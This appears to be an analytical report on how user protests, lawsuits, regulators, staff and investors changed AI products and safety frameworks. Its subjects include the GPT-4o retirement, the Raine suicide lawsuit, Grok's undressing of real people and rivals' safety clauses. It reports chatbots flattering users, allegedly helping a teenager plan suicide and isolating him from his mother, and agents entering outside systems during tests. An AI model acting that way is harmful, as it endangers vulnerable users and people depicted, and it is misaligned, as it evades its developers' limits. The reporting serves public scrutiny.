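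Around noon in California the next day, Altman said GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By August 12, all paying users had it, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. This reversal was cheap too, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers. Free users didn't get it back. OpenAI may have been most concerned about losing revenue from subscribers, but offering a second model to hundreds of millions of free users would also have been expensive.

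### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* examines 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% both. Only 41% of the posts fitted any of the study's ten categories, so about two thirds of the categorized posts expressed attachment.

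The way OpenAI removed the model also mattered. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The figure was 52% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of those.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) is a much larger study that followed the movement until the end of March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two categories.

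| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Attachment was the most common reason, but nearly two thirds of these posts fell outside that category. Language may also affect how often people express attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found it in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English posts from the first 48 hours. A company that reads only English complaints could badly misjudge what its users are losing.

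All three studies cover only people who posted in public. The posts in Wu's study came from 6,270 accounts, about ten posts each, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. Such a small group can tell a company what some users value, but not how common their view is.

### When complaints work against safety

The protesters wanted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which handled some dangerous situations worse than its replacement, GPT-5. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Outside experts later reviewed more than 1,800 answers for the company and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5, according to The Decoder.

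In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations five times each on three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored every reply out of 10. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored almost the same for empathy, at 8.73 and 8.83, but GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognising a crisis, at 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. The gap was widest in a conversation about self-harm by a minor, where GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 when the user first disclosed the self-harm and GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

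Although safer in some ways, GPT-5-mini was more willing than GPT-4o to give advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional. It scored 9.28 for the safety of its advice, compared with 9.70 for GPT-4o. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

The people most attached to a chatbot may be among the most vulnerable, though most people who wanted GPT-4o back were presumably not in danger. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

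Naito argues that attachment makes safety changes harder to introduce later, because users experience them as the loss of a companion. A company that wants to make its chatbot more cautious should therefore do so before many people become attached. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool* (2025) adds that such changes are also commercially difficult, because friendliness brings in users and revenue.

Users also protested against a safeguard. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a more careful model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o found another model answering them, and users started a new petition to end the substitution. Turley explained that it was a safety measure, and OpenAI kept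 it, although the company had earlier given in to complaints about which models it offered.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI also changed GPT-4o's successors. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that Altman wanted GPT-5 to be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users)" as GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) says the protesters' feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm. With these in place, the company announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

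That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users couldn't. Critics also pointed out that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to select it again. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the paying ones, which is still a small minority.

Posts under #keep4o peaked around the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead with it. When OpenAI removed the model in August, most people had been using it, so the company couldn't know how many would leave. By February it could see that nearly everyone had switched to other models, so the protesters could do less harm to the company by leaving.

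The campaign continued on February 28, when about thirty people held a vigil with paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to ITHome's October report in Chinese, *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*. The main petition had 23,930 signatures by then. As supporters lost hope that GPT-4o would return, they asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. In July, a coalition asked the company to at least promise not to delete them. ITHome reports that OpenAI hasn't responded.

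### The case for notice and choice

The protesters had reasonable complaints even if GPT-5 was safer. Someone who has spent months learning a model's quirks and building work around it can lose a lot when it disappears overnight, and a replacement with better average test scores doesn't restore that work. One user who relied on GPT-4o in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Altman promised users plenty of notice, but they eventually got about two weeks.

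Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that developers could keep building on GPT-4o until January 14, 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. This didn't help everyone who missed the model. Wu notes that on February 17, 2026, four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from developers, which left them with older versions.

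Users may also have been right that GPT-5 felt colder. Keeman and Keeman told every model to "be warm", which could have hidden a difference in how warm the models are by default. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, and the AI judge was their own company's product.

Users who complained about model switching were partly asking to be told when it happened. OpenAI had announced the policy, but people who select GPT-4o reasonably expect GPT-4o to answer. OpenAI could have clearly labeled every switch without weakening the safeguard.

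Giving more notice is a harder choice, because a long transition keeps a riskier model in use. OpenAI could have reduced that risk by sending sensitive conversations to the safer model and leaving GPT-4o available for everything else, roughly as it did from September 2025. If it had been ready to do this in August, it could have avoided the sudden removal that turned many users' disappointment into a protest about their rights.

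### Two features withdrawn in July 2026

Meta released an image generator called Muse Image on July 7, 2026. One feature let people tag an adult's public Instagram account to put that person in an AI-made picture. Meta included all adults with public profiles unless they opted out, and it didn't tell them when someone used their photos, according to Fstoppers' *Missed the Mark*.

Privacy advocates and celebrities' representatives objected to Meta's AI image feature, Axios reported in *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told everyone on Instagram to opt out. Meta dropped the feature on July 10 and said it had "missed the mark", according to *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* by Reuters' Bueno Rebolledo and Dey.

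On July 30, Google added a tool to Google Earth that generated fake satellite images from typed requests. Investigators and journalists use Google Earth to check whether pictures of wars and disasters are real, so they saw the danger at once. In NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), the researcher Henk van Ess described asking for scenes such as a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and said the tool had refused none of his requests. NPR also used the tool to make an image of the US Capitol under water.

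Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and put a hidden watermark in every image. It also said the pictures didn't appear to other people using Google Earth, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). But people can share screenshots outside Google Earth, and few who see one will look for a watermark. Google removed the image editor the next day and said it would work on stronger guardrails.

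Both features mainly threatened people other than their users, such as the people pictured and anyone a fake might deceive. Complaints still worked because the critics were skilled or well organised, and they could test the tools themselves and publish the results within hours. The companies also gave up very little, since both features were optional extras in much larger products.

Withdrawing the Google Earth tool couldn't stop people from making fake satellite images by other means. NPR reports that fake pictures of a damaged US base in Bahrain circulated earlier in the year, apparently made with Google Earth images and Google's AI. The new tool would have made such fakes quicker to produce.

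Competition may explain why the companies released these features so quickly. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a two-year habit of putting AI into every product and releasing it fast. A company also has less reason to spend months looking for problems before release if it can withdraw a feature after three days with little more than some bad press.

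### The flaws that leave no case

| Case | Main critics | Time before the company acted | What it gave up | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users and the press | Less than a day | An experiment | No lasting return |
| Galactica, 2022 | Scientists | Three days | A demonstration | No lasting return |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Users and journalists | Days | Long conversations | Microsoft kept it |
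| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users | Three days | Its latest update | The March version returned |
| Removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Users | One day | A simpler menu | OpenAI retired it in 2026 |
| Instagram tagging, 2026 | Actors' union, privacy advocates | Three days | An optional feature | Meta discontinued it |
| Google Earth images, 2026 | Investigators, journalists | One day | An optional feature | Google promised stronger guardrails |

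In all seven cases, critics could easily show other people what was wrong, and the company could act without building a new model. The companies acted quickly, but only after release. Their quick changes didn't necessarily make the products safer, and bringing back GPT-4o probably increased the risk for some users.

These cases can't show how often backlash corrects a flaw, because a flaw that nobody notices produces no outcry to study. Suppose companies release 100 products with one flaw each. The public notices 20 of the flaws, and complaints get 15 of them corrected. A study of only the public controversies would find that backlash worked 75% of the time, although it corrected only 15% of all the flaws.

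The cases also leave out products that companies never released because they feared an outcry. The backlash claim is mostly about these unreleased products, so famous reversals may understate how much the fear of backlash restrains companies. Internal documents and staff interviews can reveal some of these products, as they did for Google before ChatGPT.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was sycophantic enough for Altman to complain about it, but OpenAI withdrew only the April update that followed. If that update had been less extreme, the public might never have learned that the March version had a problem.

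## Products changed under pressure from courts, regulators, staff and investors

Users have little reason to complain about a flaw that pleases them, goes unnoticed or harms someone else. But a bereaved family can sue over it, a regulator can demand documents, and employees or investors can object before the product is released.

Legal risk can make a company careful even if no customer would leave. Suppose a company saves $5 million by omitting a safeguard and sees a 10% chance that a court will make it pay damages. The safeguard is worth its cost only if the award would exceed $50 million. If the payment is four years away and the interest rate is 10%, the award would have to exceed $73 million. Legal fees and bad press also cost the company money long before a verdict.

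### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company. The Raines allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation.

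The Raines blame competition, alleging that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to May 13 after learning in spring 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on May 14. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to meet that date, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The family's lawyer told TIME that OpenAI did this because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

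The complaint quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe, but it relies on press reports for the one-week figure. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, repeats the allegation and the employee's remark, so it adds little independent support.

Even if OpenAI rushed its testing, that may not have caused the harm. The Raines also object to a deliberate change in ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI previously instructed the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024 it instructed the model to offer support and crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". Longer testing might not have altered that decision. The decision also has a reasonable defence, since a flat refusal could leave someone in distress with nobody to talk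 to.

The strongest evidence against the testing concerns how OpenAI tested more than how long it spent. The Raines cite figures OpenAI published with GPT-5, which show that GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in tests with single messages, but 73.5% in longer conversations. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to test longer conversations. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

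OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's argument that his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

### The later suits

By February 2026 a San Francisco court had grouped 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them. Five of those eight concern deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

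Lawsuits can also cover harm to people other than the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Soelberg's estate filed a second suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge let the second suit continue in April 2026 because it differed enough from the first. The judge didn't decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

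It is still unclear how much of this harm companies must pay for. Product liability law covers products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. Whether a chatbot is a product also came up in an earlier suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over a teenager's death. In May 2025 a judge let most of the claims proceed. In National Law Review's interpretation, she treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. The two sides then settled, so the court never ruled on whether the chatbot was defective.

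Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its protections for young people.

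Such lawsuits make it riskier to advertise a chatbot as safe without disclosing its limitations. But a company could also reduce that risk by toning down its advertising without changing the chatbot.

### What changed for teenagers

Character.AI made the more drastic change. In October 2025, a year after the first family sued, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had demanded information from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, about how companion chatbots affect minors.

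OpenAI continued to allow teenage users but added safeguards. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and in January 2026 it added software that estimates users' ages. It may have been working on some of these safeguards before the suit, but an AFP report carried by Malay Mail attributes the age checks to the families' legal action.

ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. It is the same chatbot with different settings, instructions and filters, which OpenAI applies to accounts whose owners say they are 13 to 17 or seem to be under 18. The chatbot isn't supposed to act as if it has feelings for a teenager. Parents who link their accounts can receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

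Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for children, tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Its report *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s.

The alerts did badly in tests. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents' accounts. They discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. In weeks of other tests, the parent accounts received four alerts.

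OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, because accounts apparently need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that it had linked some of its accounts for longer, but it didn't report how many. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the result but doesn't refute it. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings, so the test at least led it to disclose a limitation parents needed to know about.

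Some measures got worse after the launch. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for crisis resources. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that, for these prompts, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share recommending a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The teen settings may not have caused the declines, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. However, the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that the chatbot reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay and that expert reviewers found much of its crisis advice sound.

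Teenagers could also avoid the safeguards. A parent could schedule hours when ChatGPT would teach rather than give answers, but the teenager could switch this off by deleting one word from a message. ChatGPT never moved test accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13.

Common Sense Media sponsored a California law on the same subject, so it had an interest in finding failures. But OpenAI's charitable foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests, which would give the testers a reason to judge ChatGPT leniently.

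Public anger has concentrated on children, and the new safeguards protect adults much less. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that OpenAI has shown it can reduce emotional attachment but has chosen not to for adults because attachment is profitable. Elgan concedes that the adult version already deflects conversations about suicide. OpenAI also has a principle of treating adults like adults, and many adults protested when it took away a model they were attached to. Still, some of the death lawsuits involve adults, which suggests that the danger doesn't end at 18.

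### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often posted the results publicly. Grok was gaining users at the time, so xAI had little reason to fear losing them.

On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could abuse the tools, but it also made them a paid feature. According to TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, paying users could still remove clothing from photographs of real people.

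Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14. The same day, X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X promised more safeguards. The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26.

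The order of events suggests that pressure from officials changed Grok after pressure from users had not, though X may also have worried about advertisers and app stores. The officials were only partly successful. On January 27, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Grok still identified users under 18 poorly and often produced sexual and violent material.

The European Union eventually banned "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures, across the whole industry. In November 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission had proposed amending the EU's AI Act, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its duties. The proposal didn't include the ban, which lawmakers added after the scandal. The amendment took effect in July 2026, and the Commission announced that the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, applied from December 2.

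Outrage over one visible harm led to a strict rule against it, but the same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

### The explicit mode that OpenAI shelved

The withdrawals that followed user complaints all came after release. More unusually, OpenAI announced a sexually explicit mode and then held it back.

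Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December. OpenAI missed that date, and on March 26, 2026, it confirmed that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Financial Times, as summarized by Malay Mail, reported that some employees had asked whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and that investors thought its reputational risks were too high for the money it might earn.

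Lawsuits probably contributed to the investors' concern. InsideHook notes that OpenAI had just given investors a list of business risks that included 14 California suits blaming ChatGPT for injuries or suicides. A sexual chatbot could have given the plaintiffs' lawyers more evidence that OpenAI encourages dependence.

Age estimation was also an obstacle. In December 2025 OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the company wanted to get better at it before launching the explicit mode. If 10 million teenagers use ChatGPT and the software mistakes even 5% of them for adults, half a million could reach the mode unless a further check stopped them. Common Sense Media's later tests with adult accounts suggest that the problem was real.

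A third explanation is that OpenAI had more important things to do. In the same week, it announced it would close its video app, Sora, as part of an effort to drop side projects and protect its lead in the AI market. If that was the main reason, competition helped to stop a risky release by making engineers' time more valuable elsewhere.

Technical difficulty best explains the delay after December, but it alone doesn't explain why OpenAI gave up on a date. A change of priorities could explain that, but it wouldn't require the long-term research into sexual conversations and emotional attachment that OpenAI said it wanted to do first. The investors' objection combines two of the explanations because they were weighing the risk against the profit, and they might have accepted the same risk for a product expected to earn more.

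OpenAI's decision didn't restrain its rivals. xAI had already released a "spicy" mode for its image generator and a flirtatious AI companion.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC opened a broader investigation in 2026, after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, entered outside computer systems during tests. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

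By early November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, and its inquiry doesn't mean that they broke the law. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the inquiry has changed a product. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. A company selling shares has to tell investors about such risks, even if it would rather not mention them to users.

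An investigation can also uncover flaws that users can't see. The FTC can compare a company's advertising with its internal documents. But both the FTC and the courts need a reason to look. The Raines say they would never have known about ChatGPT's role if they hadn't searched Adam's devices.

### How fast these routes work, and whom they bind

| Source of pressure | What changed | Approximate time | Who had to change |
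|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints, April 2025 | OpenAI began withdrawing a flattering update | Three days | OpenAI |
| First Character.AI death suit, October 2024 | No open-ended chat for minors | 13 months | Character.AI |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls | One month | OpenAI |
| Raine lawsuit and later campaign | California law on companion chatbots | 23 months | All operators the law covers |
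| Outcry and official action over Grok | Limits on editing pictures of real people | Three weeks | xAI and X |
| The same scandal | EU ban on nudification | 11 months | All companies selling in the EU |
| Staff and investors, 2025 to 2026 | No explicit mode | Five months from announcement | OpenAI |

User complaints worked fastest, partly because OpenAI could go back to an older version. Parental controls and age estimates take longer to build. The table leaves out lawsuits and inquiries that have changed nothing, so its times don't show how long such pressure usually takes to work.

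Pressure on one company doesn't reliably spread to its competitors. In November 2025, three months after the Raines sued OpenAI, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions in teenagers. It criticized Grok two months later. Rivals may have made changes that these tests didn't measure, but the suits against OpenAI hadn't made them all safe. A court ruling against one company could have more effect on the others, especially if an appeals court upheld it, because they would know what to expect.

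Laws apply more broadly. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, covers nearly all companion chatbots, a category that includes many general-purpose chatbots. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) explains that companies must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. By default, children get at most one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. The governor signed the law in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT fell short of three of the law's requirements.

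OpenAI supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, treats this as a change in how the company deals with state rules. OpenAI may have wanted to protect children, or to improve its reputation while families were suing it. It also had a competitive reason, because it had already built parental controls and a teen version, and a teenager who found them annoying could switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Once the law takes effect, that chatbot's maker will have to impose limits too.

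## What companies' rules and release decisions show about rivalry

A law such as California's binds every company it covers, but AI companies still write most of the rules on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, and some companies state in theirs what they may do if a rival is less careful. These statements are unusually direct evidence about competition because readers don't have to guess the company's motive.

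### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make an existing danger much worse, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development.

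Under the heading "Marginal risk", the framework considers what happens if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
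- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose 100 people want a chatbot's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model that helps all 100. OpenAI's safeguards now prevent very few attacks, but they still cost money and frustrate legitimate users. If OpenAI relaxed them so that they stopped only 60 people, the danger would increase little.

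This argument gets weaker once other companies use it too. If a third company relaxes its safeguards for the same reason, and the careless rival then fixes its model, attackers still have two weakened models to choose from. OpenAI doesn't say in the clause whether it would then restore its old safeguards. It added the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but OpenAI could still relax its safeguards to nearly that level if it judged that the overall risk would barely change.

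A less conspicuous rule may matter more. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from models that other companies have already released. A careless rival could therefore affect an ordinary release decision, and this rule doesn't require an announcement. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the marginal-risk clause the week it came out, and noted that OpenAI's earlier rules had barred releases above "medium risk". Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the whole document "isn't much of a commitment" because it says too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

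The clause has probably survived the changes of 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, doesn't mention rivals in its section on accepting risk, but it says the Preparedness Framework stays in use. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, it was still applying that framework in *Path to Astra*, which links to the April 2025 version. At the end of September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a framework to codify its newer practices was still in progress. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a replacement by early December.

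The August document describes a model that might have reached the Critical level, but OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause there. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to a careless rival, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has ever done so. It also doesn't cover hallucination or sycophancy, which fall outside the framework.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic had started with a stricter promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted by PC Gamer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the commitment applied to releasing models as well as developing them. Anthropic foresaw loosening these limits in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version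 2.0, in October 2024, added a footnote, much like OpenAI's later clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic removed the promise on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) says Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

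Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", it wrote in a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). This is the collective action problem from the economic models, described by a company that faces it. However, every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

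The argument is also convenient, because a company that no longer wants to keep a burdensome promise would rather blame its rivals than admit it. But Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, and it risked that reputation by saying that competition had changed its rules. This is the case of weakened safeguards in which a company most plainly gave rivalry as the reason.

Anthropic's replacement policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for more disclosure but leaves the company freer to act. It includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and outside review of those reports. AI Coachella Valley says the reports are due every three to six months. The policy also has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Tech Newsday notes in *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) that Anthropic can now decide for itself whether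 to continue development.

According to TIME, Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise to delay would not apply if they thought the company was in second place. In the race model, too, a team with a bigger lead can take more safety precautions.

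The competition claim predicts weaker safeguards and less disclosure, but here Anthropic gave up a safeguard and promised more disclosure. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders can learn more from a published risk report than from a promise to pause, but they can't make the company stop.

The original promise may still have helped shape legislation. GovAI writes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them change it if they publish their reasons. The law would have required Anthropic to explain why it removed the pause, but would not have prevented the removal. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy by the end of May.

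Public criticism peaked much later. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have wanted stricter safeguards. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

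Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time the next day. The shares closed 17% above the offer price, according to the Associated Press' "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever". The statement clearly didn't frighten investors away, though nobody can say where the shares would have closed without it. Consumers still rewarded Anthropic for its stand against the Pentagon three days after it dropped the promise.

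### How other companies' rules treat rivals

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies of nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, set thresholds for dangerous abilities. The policies differ in how much a rival's behaviour can affect a company's response to those abilities.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is closest to OpenAI's. It says that some safeguards do society little good unless all the relevant companies adopt them, and that Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others do the same. Google's wording requires neither a specific careless release nor a public announcement before anything changes, whereas OpenAI's clause requires both.

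Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, defines danger partly by comparison with rivals' models. Meta says it will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios if it can't reduce the risk. On a literal reading, Meta's model no longer meets that definition if a rival's public model already gives the same help, even if Meta has changed nothing about its own.

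xAI relies more on numbers. METR notes its heavy use of quantitative benchmarks, and its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets limits such as dishonest answers on less than half the questions in a test called MASK. A fixed limit doesn't loosen when a competitor releases something worse. But xAI chose the limit, and a model that lies on 49% of such questions would pass.

### Shorter tests and late reports

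These clauses describe what companies might do. It is harder to establish what they have done to their testing, because the most striking claims come from anonymous sources.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The claim that OpenAI limited GPT-4o's tests to one week in 2024 also rests on anonymous employees. OpenAI said at the time that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff.

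Some accounts were on the record. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". METR wrote in April 2025 that it had relatively little time to examine OpenAI's o3 model before release. Neither statement shows how long OpenAI's own staff spent testing, but both are consistent with the anonymous accounts.

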